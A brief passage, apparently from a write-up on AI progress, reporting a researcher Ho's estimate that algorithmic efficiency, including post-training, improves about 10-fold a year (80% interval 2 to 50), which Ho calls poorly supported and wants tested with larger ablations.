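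Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence for this shoddy and would like to see the ablations repeated with far more compute, along with experiments on data and post-training.
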